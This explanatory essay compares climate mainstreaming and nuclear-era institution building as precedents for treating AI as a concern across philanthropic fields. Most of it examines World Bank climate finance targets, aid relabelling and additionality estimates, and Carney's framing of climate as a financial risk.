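# Climate mainstreaming and the nuclear age as precedents for treating AI as a concern of every field

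## What does it mean to build one concern into every field?

Governments came to treat both climate change and nuclear weapons as a concern for nearly every branch of public life. Existing aid agencies, financial regulators and armed forces began to consider climate in their ordinary work, a practice known as mainstreaming. For nuclear weapons, governments founded new agencies, paid for a new class of experts and built up whole branches of science, and the older ministries had to adjust. Since about 2025, a number of funders and researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) should be treated as a similarly broad concern, and that people who work on health, poverty, education or animal welfare should re-examine their work with AI in mind. The two earlier cases show what happened to money, decisions and institutions after governments accepted this kind of argument.

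### Mainstreaming, policy integration and the lens

Mainstreaming means requiring existing bodies to take account of one concern in all their ordinary work, instead of leaving it to a separate programme. *How 'climate mainstreaming' can address climate change and further development goals* gives the example of an aid programme to improve hygiene in informal outdoor food markets. After mainstreaming, the programme would also teach vendors why refrigeration matters during a heatwave, when bacteria grow faster. Its purpose would still be food safety, but it would now plan for climate as well.

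The alternative is a stand-alone programme, an office with its own budget, staff and targets that works only on the one concern. *Political commitment in organising municipal responses to climate adaptation* (Uittenbroek, Janssen-Jansen and colleagues, 2014) calls this the dedicated approach when discussing how cities prepare for climate change. It rests on direct political commitment, which means that politicians put the subject on the agenda, allocate resources to it and adopt a clear policy.

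Each arrangement has a weakness. Residents can blame a city's flood office when cellars flood, but that office cannot tell the roads department where to lay asphalt. If every department must consider flooding, the rule covers the roads department, but nobody in particular is responsible for the flooded cellars. The usual worry about mainstreaming is this kind of dilution, in which a cause loses force because it is spread over many bodies and none of them is responsible for results.

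Scholars use the term policy integration for the extent to which a concern is built into the goals, rules and decisions of other policy fields. It is a way of measuring how much an authority's mainstreaming has achieved. The literature developed around the environment, and Persson's review of it, *Environmental Policy Integration* (2004), found the concept "elastic and vague" and traced the vagueness to two disagreements.

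Writers disagree about how much weight a ministry must give the environment to have integrated it. Some hold that a transport or farm ministry must give environmental aims priority when they clash with roads or harvests. Others ask only that the ministry consider them. Writers also disagree about whether integration describes a process or an output. If a ministry commissions a careful environmental study of a motorway and then builds the motorway exactly as planned, it has integrated the environment in its process but not in its output. Persson found several sets of criteria for checking procedures, but a lack of criteria for judging whether ordinary policy had changed.

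A cross-cutting lens is looser than either. It is a question that people ask about every cause or programme: how does this one development change the problem, the tools and the priorities? No authority has to require it, and the answer may be that nothing changes. A mainstreaming duty, by contrast, usually obliges a body to produce something, such as an assessment, a label or a paragraph in a plan, whether or not the concern matters much to the case at hand.

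### From the environment to gender to climate

*Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the United Nations' World Commission on Environment and Development, led by Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, is the classic statement of the idea. The commission objected to how industrial countries had reacted to the pollution of the 1950s and 1960s, which was to add environment agencies, staffed mainly by scientists, to their existing governments. The agencies achieved a good deal in monitoring, research and law, but their mandates covered only the effects of pollution, while the ministries for the economy, energy and agriculture controlled the policies that caused it. Environment officials usually heard of a damaging new policy long after the effective decision, and even when they heard in time, they mostly lacked the authority to act.

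The commission proposed making sustainable development part of every agency's mandate and holding the powerful ministries directly accountable for the ecological results of their policies, programmes and budgets. It also wanted governments to publish an annual audit of the country's environmental assets alongside the fiscal budget. The commission made the best-known case for mainstreaming, but it also asked governments to keep and strengthen their separate environment agencies.

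The commission did more to popularise the principle than to invent it. IEEP's *Environmental policy integration in the EU* (2022) traces the European version to the early 1980s, when the European Community's environmental programme for 1982–1986 put integration at the top of its priorities. The Single European Act of 1986 gave the principle legal force, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 strengthened the wording, so that environmental requirements "must be integrated" into other Community policies. The same year, the Rio Earth Summit devoted a chapter of Agenda 21, its action plan, to the subject. Persson points out that the chapter mostly covered politically safe procedures such as reviews, monitoring and indicators, and contained no timetables or commitments to measurable environmental results. She also cites Julia Hertin and Frans Berkhout's 2001 judgement that integration had until then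 served mainly as a rhetorical reference point.

Advocates for women's equality took up the approach next. At the Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing in 1995, governments agreed on a platform that asks them to analyse a policy's effects on women and men "before decisions are taken", as quoted in a fact sheet from the Swiss organisation humanrights.ch. Two years later the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the definition that most agencies still use. The United Nations' *Mainstreaming the gender perspective into all policies and programmes* (1997) defines gender mainstreaming as the process of assessing what any planned action implies for women and men, in all areas and at all levels, from design to evaluation.

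The Council anticipated how such a duty could fail and told agencies not to assume that any issue was gender-neutral. It wanted binding institutional directives instead of discretionary guidelines, data broken down by sex, and senior managers held accountable for results. It also wrote that mainstreaming does not replace targeted programmes for women or specialist gender units. The evidence on dilution, discussed later, addresses whether agencies followed these instructions.

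Climate mainstreaming followed in the 2000s, through foreign aid. In April 2006 ministers from the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, adopted the *Declaration on Integrating Climate Change Adaptation into Development Co-operation* (2006). Adaptation means coping with the effects of climate change, rather than cutting emissions, which is called mitigation. The ministers declared that adaptation was not a "stand alone" agenda and undertook to build it into development planning, including country assistance strategies, poverty reduction plans, long-term investment plans and environmental impact assessments. The declaration also calls for tools to screen projects for climate risk. It sets no funding amounts or deadlines, and its signatories promised only to "work to" do these things.

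All three campaigns use very similar wording. Each gives an existing body a question to ask before it acts and recommends an instrument for recording the answer. They also share a weakness. The researchers who offered the food-market example report that critics mock the lazy version of climate mainstreaming as "just add climate and stir". When the researchers reviewed documents from UN food and agriculture agencies, they found that climate mainstreaming lagged behind gender mainstreaming on strategic planning, leadership, organisational culture and accountability. They advised combining the broad duty with specific climate projects, roughly as Brundtland's commission had recommended in 1987.

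### Three routes into other fields

Mainstreaming is only one way a large change reaches people who did not set out to work on it. Three ways matter here.

Climate mainstreaming has mostly taken the form of added duties or labels. A treaty, ministry or board instructs existing bodies to consider something new, report on it or tag their spending with it. This is quick and cheap because nobody has to staff a new organisation, but it also means the next minister can withdraw the instruction without closing anything down.

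In the approach that nuclear policy mostly followed, a government creates new institutions with their own money, staff and legal powers, and the people inside them develop knowledge that nobody else has. Older institutions then change because they depend on that knowledge. After 1945 diplomats and generals had to learn a vocabulary that physicists and civilian analysts had worked out, so nobody needed to order the foreign ministry to consider nuclear weapons. Universities reorganised their laboratories around a new source of funds.

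Adopting a technology is also different from making it a concern of every field. Factories and households adopted electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology (one that spreads through most of the economy), because it was useful to them, and no one required them to take it into account. AI is already spreading through charitable foundations in the same way. The Johnson Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy* reports a 2025 survey of 215 foundation leaders by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, in which 81% of foundations used AI to some extent and only 4% used it systematically across the organisation. These figures measure only adoption, and a foundation can use a chatbot to summarise every grant application without ever asking whether AI has changed the problem its grants are for.

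The routes overlap in practice. Climate change has also led to new bodies, including a scientific panel and several funds, and nuclear weapons have also added duties to existing ones. The classification reflects the route each case relied on most.

### Two short chronologies

The climate precedent spans almost four decades. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the science, and agreed the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992. From 1998 the OECD asked donor countries to label their aid projects with Rio markers, which record whether climate is a principal aim, a significant aim or not an aim of the project. According to *Adaptation in national development and climate change planning* (Drutschinin, Campillo and Corfee-Morlot, 2015), the OECD followed the 2006 declaration by creating a task team on adaptation in 2007 and publishing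 guidance for aid agencies in 2009, and it had marker data on adaptation from 2010. In 2010 the US Department of Defense discussed climate change in its main planning review. In 2015 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the largest economies, launched a task force on how companies should disclose climate risk. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time.

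Nuclear institutions developed much faster at the start. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed a law creating the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency in charge of weapons development and nuclear power. The RAND Corporation, where civilian analysts later developed much of the theory of deterrence, became an independent research institute in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and President Truman created a federal civil defence agency the following year. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and the State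 Department absorbed the arms control agency in 1999, but the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore continued after both agencies were gone.

### AI as a cross-cutting lens

A funder of malaria nets, vaccines and nurse training relies on a forecast, usually unwritten, that clinics, drug prices, government budgets and the cost of saving a life will look broadly the same in ten years. In June 2026 Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, wrote that global health philanthropy had historically assumed "relative continuity with the past". She was announcing a call for proposals on global health under transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. The funder expected to allocate $10–30 million. It was open to research and policy work but especially keen to seed new organisations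 and pay for direct implementation.

Applying the lens to the portfolio means working through its three parts, starting with how the problem may change. *AI Is Reshaping the World* (Forster and Iyer, 2026) describes a foundation that works on health equity and must now consider AI decision tools that influence which patients receive care and when. These tools can widen the gaps the foundation exists to close, or catch disease earlier.

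AI may also change the tools a field uses. *AI for Health*, by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, describes a review that began in late 2025 with 258 organisations already using AI in health care, so a funder of nurse training can compare that training with these uses of AI.

Considering AI may also change a field's priorities, including how soon to spend money. Coefficient Giving reasons that AI, if developed safely, could make the world so much richer that global health will need less charity later, which favors spending a fixed sum sooner. This is modest evidence that considering AI changes priorities, since AI is only one of the funder's reasons. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money, had long preferred to spend faster anyway.

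Advisers to foundations have begun to separate this exercise from using AI. FSG's *AI and Philanthropy* (2026) distinguishes four activities: a foundation's own use of AI, help for grantees to use it, "strategic adaptation", and attempts to shape how companies and governments develop and govern the technology. In strategic adaptation, which is another name for the lens, a foundation asks whether AI changes the problem it works on and moves its resources if so. Forster and Iyer want foundations to ask which assumptions in their strategy no longer hold, and they mention that Porticus and Laudes Foundation have publicly sought analysts to examine how AI affects their grant programmes. Forster advises funders on AI and Iyer is a managing director at FSG, which consults for foundations, so both have a professional interest in foundations concluding that AI affects their strategy.

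Looking at a field through the lens of AI can also lead to a modest conclusion. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben_West (2025) spent about two days on the question and tentatively concluded that radical changes to animal welfare work were not yet warranted, though some ideas deserved a researcher's time. They presented this as rough notes and it should be weighed as such, but a mainstreaming rule would have left little room for the finding.

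Others propose something closer to founding a new programme for AI than to re-examining old ones. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an October 2025 essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, addresses effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. MacAskill rejects a return to the movement's original causes and urges it to take on the transition to AGI as part of its identity.

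### Four tests

Four questions make the climate and nuclear cases comparable. The first is whether a body spent more on the concern than it would have spent anyway. If an aid agency puts a climate label on an irrigation scheme it had already approved, its reported climate spending rises but its actual spending does not change.

A project that officials stopped, redesigned or approved because of the new concern is better evidence that decisions changed than a count of documents. Strategies and assessments are easy to count, and Persson noticed that evaluators tend to count them.

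One question is whether mainstreaming helps or hurts the cause, meaning the concern itself, such as safety from climate damage or nuclear war. The host field also has a stake, because money and attention that go to climate may come out of schools or clinics, and a public quarrel over the concern can damage both the cause and the field.

One test is whether the change survived a new government. An instruction to staff can disappear in a week, but removing a statute takes a vote. Agencies with paid staff, and professions with their own journals and university posts, have people who will defend them. For a private foundation, the nearest equivalent to a new government is a new president or a donor who changes their mind.

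## How did climate enter development aid, and did it take money from other aid?

Climate entered development aid largely through a promise of money. The 2006 declaration on adaptation named no sum, but at the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen, rich countries promised poorer ones "new and additional" finance approaching $30 billion for 2010–2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that goal in 2022, two years late. Gabbatiss (2024), in *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'*, gives the OECD's totals as $83.3 billion for 2020 and $115.9 billion for 2022, with public money making up $94.2 billion of the 2022 total.

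Little climate finance came through new climate institutions. In 2020, governments gave $31.4 billion directly to other countries, development banks accounted for $33.2 billion, and dedicated climate funds supplied $3.5 billion, according to OECD figures reproduced in *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition?* (Miller, Roger and colleagues, 2023). Government ministries and development banks were already paying for roads, power lines and schools, so they had to decide how much of an ordinary project to count as climate finance. Much of the argument about whether climate took money from other aid depends on how they decided.

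### One road, two ways of counting

Governments that give aid directly, known as bilateral donors, label their projects with the OECD's Rio markers, which show whether climate is a principal or significant aim. Mitigation and adaptation have separate markers. An official chooses the label based on a project's documents, and climate counts as a principal aim only if the donor would not have funded the project without it. Because a marker applies to a whole project and gives no amount of money, donors that report their climate finance to the UN multiply the project's budget by a coefficient they choose themselves. Most count the whole budget when climate is the principal aim, and a common figure for a significant aim is 40%.

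Development banks split a project into parts to count its climate finance. For mitigation, according to Miller and colleagues, a bank counts only the component that directly contributes to cutting emissions. For adaptation, it estimates the cost of the specific activities that help people cope with a changing climate. The World Bank calls the result climate co-benefits. In its *2026 – Climate Finance Update* (2026), it defines them as the portion of a development investment that also reduces emissions or makes people, infrastructure and economies more resilient, and adds that they "are not separate from development finance".

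A rural roads programme in Tanzania shows how the two methods differ. In fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), the World Bank committed a further $100 million to it. The Bank's project list for that year counts $45 million of this as adaptation and $5 million as mitigation, so the programme adds $50 million to the Bank's climate finance. If a bilateral donor had provided the same money, its officials would probably have marked climate as a significant aim rather than the main one, since the programme exists to connect villages. With a coefficient of 40%, the donor would report $40 million. A donor that counts significant projects in full would report $100 million, and one whose officials thought climate incidental would report nothing.

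The component method is the stricter of the two, because staff have to tie each dollar to an activity. The largest item on the 2025 list, a $4.8 billion operation to keep Ukraine's public administration running, has a climate share of zero. But the shares still depend on judgement, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The Bank gave an Ethiopian expressway project a climate share of 10.5% and a rural road project in north-west Pakistan 50%, and the list does not itemise the drains, embankments or culverts behind either figure.

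### The World Bank's targets, from 28% to none

The World Bank is the largest of the development banks and supplied half of their climate finance to low- and middle-income countries between 2021 and 2025. Until 2005 it committed less than $1 billion a year to climate, all of it for mitigation, according to *What Counts as Climate?* (Núñez-Mujica, Ramachandran and Morris, 2023). In 2016, after the Paris Agreement, the Bank adopted its first Climate Change Action Plan, with a target of 28% of lending by 2020. It reached 31% in fiscal 2019, according to Devex's *World Bank boosts climate funding but activists fret over gas deals*. When the World Bank (2021) announced a second plan, for 2021–25, it raised the target to 35% and spoke of helping countries "fully integrate" their climate and development goals.

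Ajay Banga, who became the Bank's president in 2023, raised the target again. At COP28, the UN climate summit in Dubai that December, the Bank pledged that climate finance would make up 45% of its lending in fiscal 2025, with the public-sector part split evenly between adaptation and mitigation. Banga later said of the even split that "these are just random numbers I pulled out", and explained that he had not wanted poorer countries to feel ignored. The Bank nearly met the main target a year early, with climate finance of $42.6 billion, or 44% of lending, in fiscal 2024, according to the World Bank's *Climate Finance* (2024). The share reached 48% in fiscal 2025. *Grading the World Bank Group on climate justice principles* (2026), by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, puts that year's sum at a record $50.8 billion. The Bank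 missed the even split, since adaptation received $16.6 billion, or about 42%, of the $39.2 billion in climate finance from its two public-sector lending arms.

By then the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, wanted the Bank to drop the target. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Bank and the IMF to return to their core missions, as part of the Trump administration's campaign against climate policy in finance. In April 2026, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, he said the Bank should "jettison" the 45% target because it "breeds inefficiency, distorts economic decision making". He also wanted the Bank to finance gas, oil and coal.

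Most other shareholders disagreed. In October 2025, 19 of the Bank's 25 directors signed a letter endorsing its climate work. According to the Straits Times' *World Bank to drop climate lending goal* (2026), a Reuters report, the directors for the United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declined to sign, and those for India and Japan abstained. France's development minister made a late public plea for the target on 25 June 2026. The World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026) reports that a bloc of nearly 100 countries, many of them borrowers, also wanted the Bank to keep its climate commitments.

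Borrowers' priorities are less clear than either camp claims. *Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2026) cites a poll in which 79% of officials from developing countries wanted development banks to invest in solar power and only 13% wanted gas plants. *The Crisis of Climate and Development Finance* (Kenny, 2025) cites the Bank's own surveys in 43 client countries in 2020 and 2021, where on average fewer than 6% of respondents put climate among their country's top three development priorities. These answers are compatible, since an energy official can prefer solar panels to a gas plant because they are cheaper, without ranking climate above schools.

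On 29 June 2026, the day before the plan was due to lapse, the World Bank (2026) announced that it would retire both the 45% target and the older 35% one. It kept the plan, which it has extended indefinitely according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's Climate Change Action Plan extended despite US pressure* (2026), and asked its Independent Evaluation Group to review it. Staff will still report climate co-benefits for every project, with quarterly and annual totals for the board. They will also keep tracking net greenhouse gas emissions and the number of people with greater resilience to climate risks, which the Bank presents as a move "from inputs to outcomes". The International Development Association, the arm that makes loans and grants to the poorest countries, keeps its own 45% target until 2028. Jenny Chapman, the British development minister, called the result a compromise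 and said it had not been clear that the plan would survive.

The Bank dropped the target after two and a half years, once one large shareholder turned against it, but the procedures staff had built around it survived. The Bank later reported $48 billion in climate finance for fiscal 2026, or 44% of commitments. That year ended one day after the announcement, so the figure doesn't show how the Bank lends without a target. The fiscal 2027 results will be the first evidence of that.

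### Did the targets change what the Bank paid for?

Reported climate finance from the World Bank's two public-sector arms rose from $17.2 billion in 2020 to $39.2 billion in 2025, according to Gabbatiss. *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes such growth as proof that targets work and says the 2021 plan "delivered impressive levels of finance". But staff can raise the total either by lending for different things or by counting more of their existing lending as climate finance, and the total doesn't show which they did.

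Kaya and Leblebicioglu, in a 2025 article in the journal *Climatic Change*, found that the share of World Bank projects claiming some adaptation finance rose from 7% in 2010 to 86% in 2021, and the share claiming some mitigation finance rose from 12% to 78%. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, cites these figures in *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?* (2025). He adds that projects with a climate share below 25% account for most of the increase, and that they are often in fields with little traditional connection to climate. He sees two possible causes. Staff may have added climate components to projects about something else, which is what mainstreaming is meant to achieve, or they may have searched harder for components that already qualified.

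Núñez-Mujica and colleagues read what the Bank had published about all 2,554 projects, out of about 12,000, that it had tagged as climate-related between 2000 and 2022. In 829 of them the climate share was 20% or less, and for several hundred they could find no clear link to climate. The tagged projects included tax reform, digital identity cards, payment systems and 142 education projects. One education project, in Guyana, was meant to improve mathematics teaching in primary schools and the training of health students at the university. The Bank had counted 6% of it as adaptation without mentioning climate in the summary.

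This evidence shows what project documents record better than what the projects do, since a summary can omit a flood-proof classroom roof that the engineers designed. Projects with small climate shares also account for little of the money. Of the $119 billion in climate finance that the three researchers counted, $37.4 billion went to projects that the Bank had classed as entirely about climate. World Bank staff led by Stéphane Hallegatte made a similar objection after the Center for Global Development repeated the exercise for fiscal 2023 and 2024. They wrote that interventions with a climate share under 10% supply only a fifth of the Bank's climate finance. The think tank replied in *The World Bank and Climate Projects* that it had counted projects, not dollars, and that 630 of the 925 projects it examined had climate shares under 10%.

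Hallegatte and his colleagues also defended the Bank by arguing that these are development projects that happen to use low-emission technology, not climate projects. That fairly describes a bus line or a solar mini-grid in a place that needed transport or power anyway. The think tank accepted the examples but drew the opposite conclusion. If the Bank can report $43 billion of climate finance and also say that it does not do climate projects, nobody can tell how its lending would differ if it had never had a target.

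Kenny's paper is the most direct attempt to find out. He looked in the Bank's published data for the traces an ambitious target would leave. One would be a shift of lending towards the sectors where most climate work happens, which he took to be agriculture, energy, transport, and water and sanitation. Their combined share of lending fell from 43.3% in fiscal 2015 to 37.4% in fiscal 2024, with a low of 27.6% in fiscal 2020, when health and social protection took an unusually large share. Energy's share rose from 11.3% to 17.4%, but transport and water lost more. The measure is crude, since energy's share would stay the same if the Bank switched its lending from gas plants to solar farms. Still, the decline makes it unlikely that the targets moved large sums from schools and clinics into infrastructure.

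If climate concerns changed which projects the Bank funded, its cost-benefit analyses would also show it. Bank economists put a notional price on each tonne of carbon, called the shadow price of carbon, and can recalculate a project's economic return with that price included. A project must meet a minimum return, the hurdle rate. Kenny read 50 appraisal documents and found no whole project that met the hurdle rate only because of the carbon price, and none that would have failed because of it. In a few cases the carbon price did justify a component, such as grid reinforcement in Eswatini, which had a negative return until the economists added the value of lower emissions. For a Chinese project on low-carbon cities, the Bank counted $233 million of $250 million as mitigation, yet avoided emissions made up only about 7% of the project's estimated net value. Kenny could see only projects that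 reached a formal appraisal, so he might have missed higher-emission projects that staff had dropped earlier.

Kenny did find one sign that climate aims changed choices. Among the 148 projects from 2024 for which the Bank had published a return that excluded climate benefits, those with a larger adaptation share tended to have lower returns, even after he removed the extreme values. He found no such pattern for mitigation. A sea wall in the Marshall Islands had an expected return below 2%, just above the 1.4% minimum that the Bank had set. A lender interested only in economic return would probably not have chosen it, but it may still be the right project for people on a low-lying atoll. Kenny warns that such calculations are "more art than science" and that he has shown only an association.

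The amount of money labelled as climate finance was also a poor guide to how much emissions would fall. Ten of the Bank's active projects accounted for about half of the 216 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that it expected all of them to cut each year. Those ten cost $2.1 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Bank labelled as mitigation finance in 2024 alone. That year it counted $25 million of a rural roads project in Ethiopia as mitigation, although it expected the roads to raise emissions by increasing traffic.

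Kenny calls his evidence "suggestive at best" and concludes that the target probably changed the Bank's portfolio only at the margin. That would weaken both sides of the dispute, since Bessent's complaint that the target distorted decisions and advocates' claim that it delivered climate investment both depend on its having changed many decisions. The Hindustan Times' *The World Bank has ditched its climate targets* reports that some people inside the Bank expect dropping the target to make no difference either, because staff could repackage climate projects and have the board approve them as development loans.

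### How much of the money was new?

Governments never agreed what "new and additional" climate finance should be additional to. Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Baselines for the New Climate Goal*, call the lack of a clear baseline a major shortcoming of the $100 billion goal. Suppose a country gave $100 million in aid in 2009, none of it for climate, and $120 million ten years later, including $40 million for climate. Compared with 2009, $20 million of the climate finance is new and the other $20 million came out of other aid. If the country's economy also grew by 20%, it is giving the same share of its income as before, and one could say that none of the money is new. If the government would have cut aid to $80 million without its climate promise, all $40 million is new.

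That last comparison matters most, but no one can observe it, so researchers use a past level of aid as a stand-in. In *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?*, Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021) estimated the most that could be new by assuming that all growth in development finance since 2009 had gone to climate. Even so, almost half of the OECD's figure was not new. France and Japan had reported large increases in climate aid without raising their total aid much, and the United States, which had championed the goal in 2009, had made no additional contribution.

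*How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?*, a Center for Global Development paper by Kenny, compares two baselines on the same data: aid in dollars and aid as a share of donors' national income. It leaves out aid that could never count as climate finance, such as the cost of housing refugees in the donor country. The remaining aid was $103 billion in 2009 and $143 billion in 2021, about 0.25% of donors' national income in both years. Donors claimed at least $46 billion of climate aid in 2021. The $40 billion increase in aid was enough to cover most of that claim, but aid had not grown as a share of income. Kenny prefers the income baseline because, under the dollar baseline, a country can claim additional finance while giving a shrinking share of its income.

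For 2022, the year in which donors finally met the goal, the same think tank gave its estimate to the climate news site Carbon Brief. Gabbatiss reports that total aid had risen by $67.2 billion since 2009, while public climate finance stood at $94.2 billion, so at least $27 billion must have come from existing aid. This method tends to overstate the amount taken from other aid because it counts all climate finance in 2022 as if it should be new, including whatever donors already gave in 2009. It also tends to understate the amount because some of the growth in aid by 2022 went to Ukraine and to housing refugees.

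The comparison by Miller and colleagues, who worked at the London think tank ODI, ends in 2019, before the pandemic distorted the figures. The table compares these estimates. Its last column shows the largest share of reported climate finance that growth in aid could have covered. For Miller and colleagues and for Gabbatiss, that share comes from dividing one of their figures by another.

| Source | Baseline | Growth in aid or public finance | Climate finance reported | Most that could be new |
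|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | 2009 aid as a share of donors' income | about $0 | at least $46bn (2021) | none |
| Center for Global Development | 2009 aid in dollars | about $40bn | at least $46bn (2021) | about 90% |
| Miller and colleagues | Average for 2009–14, against 2015–19 | $26.4bn | $59.2bn (2019) | 45% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2009, against 2019 | $33.4bn | $59.2bn (2019) | 56% |
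| Gabbatiss | 2009 aid in dollars, against 2022 | $67.2bn | $94.2bn (2022) | 71% |

The table's estimates of how much climate finance was new money range from none to about nine-tenths, and the two that differ most use the same data. Under every baseline, some of the climate finance that donors reported was money they would have counted as ordinary aid in 2009.

### Did health and education pay for it?

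Climate finance that is not new money was not necessarily taken from clinics. Miller and colleagues distinguish between repurposing, realigning and rebadging existing money. A donor repurposes money if, for example, it closes a coal plant with funds that would have connected villages to the grid, and development suffers. It realigns money if it connects the same villages with solar panels instead of a diesel generator. Whether the villagers gain or lose then depends on cost and reliability. It rebadges money if it builds what it was always going to build but now counts it as climate finance. This makes no difference to the villagers, but it harms the climate goal and the trust of governments that believed the promise.

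To see which sectors the money came from, the four researchers combined OECD records from 2009 to 2019 covering 38 sectors and 88 donors and banks. They estimated how a provider's total funding for each sector changed in a year when its climate finance rose by a dollar. If climate finance were taking money from education, education funding would tend to fall in those years. They found no systematic fall in any sector. Energy and transport received 56 cents of each extra climate dollar from bilateral donors and 74 cents of each one from development banks.

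Total funding for energy and transport barely changed, though. The development banks reported $8.3 billion more climate finance for transport in 2019 than in 2009, while their total transport lending grew by only $0.4 billion. In energy, they reported $8.5 billion more climate finance, while their total lending fell. The new climate finance therefore came mainly from existing energy and transport budgets, which staff had either redirected toward climate goals or relabelled as climate finance. The researchers could not distinguish redirected from relabelled money using sector totals, so they called for a study of individual projects.

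Their finding is the best available evidence against the fear that climate aid took money from health and schools, but they describe their paper as emerging analysis, produced rapidly. A statistical test that looks at one sector at a time could miss a cut spread thinly over thirty. Their data also end in 2019. For 2022, the Center for Global Development attributed $6.5 billion of that year's rise in climate finance to other bilateral aid, because development aid outside the emergencies had fallen. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made the sensible point to Carbon Brief that diverting aid is not bad in itself, and that it depends on "what it's being taken from and going to".

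A study of sectors can also miss a shift in aid between countries. Mitigation money does most good in middle-income countries, where emissions are high, while aid for poverty does most good in the poorest. Kenny reports that aid to low-income countries was $31 billion in 2011 and $32 billion in 2023, and that it fell per person. These countries received $11 billion of the $116 billion in climate finance for 2022. He thinks the accounting rules encourage donors to favor richer developing countries, because a donor can make a profitable loan to one, count part of it as aid and count all of it as climate finance. A grant to Burundi costs the donor far more per dollar reported. Climate finance is only one possible cause of the shift, since the war in Ukraine and refugee costs also drew on aid over those years.

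Kenny compared the $185 billion in mitigation aid that countries received between 2000 and 2020 with the change in their emissions per dollar of output, and found no sign that countries with more aid became cleaner. This does not prove that the projects failed, because donors may have sent money to places whose energy use was about to grow. But defenders of the diversion cannot use these totals as evidence of a climate gain to weigh against the loss to other aid.

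### Cuts to aid and a larger climate goal

Since 2025 this debate has taken place while aid budgets shrink. The United States has cut aid sharply, and Britain, France and Germany have announced large reductions. A forecast that Kenny cited in May 2025 put global aid in 2027 at about a third below its peak, after inflation, assuming the United States would cut its aid by two-thirds between 2025 and 2027. Even then, aid would be above its level of eight years earlier. Kenny and a colleague estimated that the American cuts of the first few months of 2025 might lead to 500,000 additional deaths a year, mostly from AIDS. Climate finance did not cause these cuts, which are much larger than any displacement that researchers have traced to it.

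At the UN summit in Baku in 2024, governments raised the climate finance goal to $300 billion a year by 2035. Kenny calculates that climate projects already take more than a third of the aid that pays for investment in developing countries, about $46 billion of $125 billion in 2022. If the goal triples and aid supplies the same proportion of it, climate projects would need more than all of that aid. Kenny means this as a warning, and governments can also use development banks, which can borrow on the markets and lend far more than their shareholders pay in. Worldwide, these banks committed a record $162.5 billion of climate finance in 2025, according to Brookings. But most of this is loans, which suit a solar farm with paying customers better than a flood wall or a clinic in a country already deep in debt.

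Labanya Prakash Jena, of the Climate and Sustainability Initiative in India, told Down To Earth that the main risk from losing the World Bank's target is to flood defences, vulnerable farms and protection from urban heat, which depend on subsidised money. He expects private investors to keep financing commercially attractive renewable power. A donor with a smaller aid budget can still report more climate finance every year by labelling a larger share of its remaining projects as climate-related.

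## How did climate risk enter financial regulation, and how much was reversed?

Aid agencies took up climate because their governments had promised money for it. Bank and insurance supervisors had no such promise to keep. Their job is to stop financial firms from failing in ways that hurt the public, and they rarely have a legal duty to cut emissions, so climate change had to be presented to them as a threat to the firms they supervised. Mark Carney made that case in 2015, when he was both governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board.

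### Carney's argument

Carney (2015) gave the speech *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* to insurers at Lloyd's of London ten weeks before the Paris climate summit. The title refers to the fact that most of the damage from warming will arrive after the period that the people in charge plan for. Central banks set interest rates with about two years in view, and financial stability officials look ahead about a decade, roughly the length of a credit cycle. Carney warned that once climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might already be too late, because warming depends on total past emissions and delay makes the remaining cuts steeper.

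He described three ways climate change could hurt financial firms. Physical risk is the loss from floods, storms and other weather that damages property or disrupts trade. Inflation-adjusted insured losses from such events had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year in the decade before the speech. Not all of that rise came from warming, but Lloyd's had estimated that 20 centimetres of sea-level rise since the 1950s added 30% to New York's insured losses from Superstorm Sandy.

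Liability risk arises if people who suffer climate damage sue the companies they hold responsible, and those companies' insurers have to pay. Carney gave asbestos as an example of claims that build slowly. Analysts expected it to cost US insurers $85 billion. He thought it was too early to press the comparison with climate claims, since most climate lawsuits had failed.

Transition risk is the risk of losses from the shift away from fossil fuels. To keep warming below two degrees, the world could burn only between a fifth and a third of its proven reserves of oil, gas and coal, so companies that own the rest might be worth much less than their share prices implied. Fossil fuel companies and the energy-hungry industries around them made up about a third of the world's shares and bonds. Carney did not object to investors revaluing these companies, but he feared they would do it all at once,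 in what he called a climate "Minsky moment". The term refers to the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how abrupt falls in asset prices follow long periods of calm.

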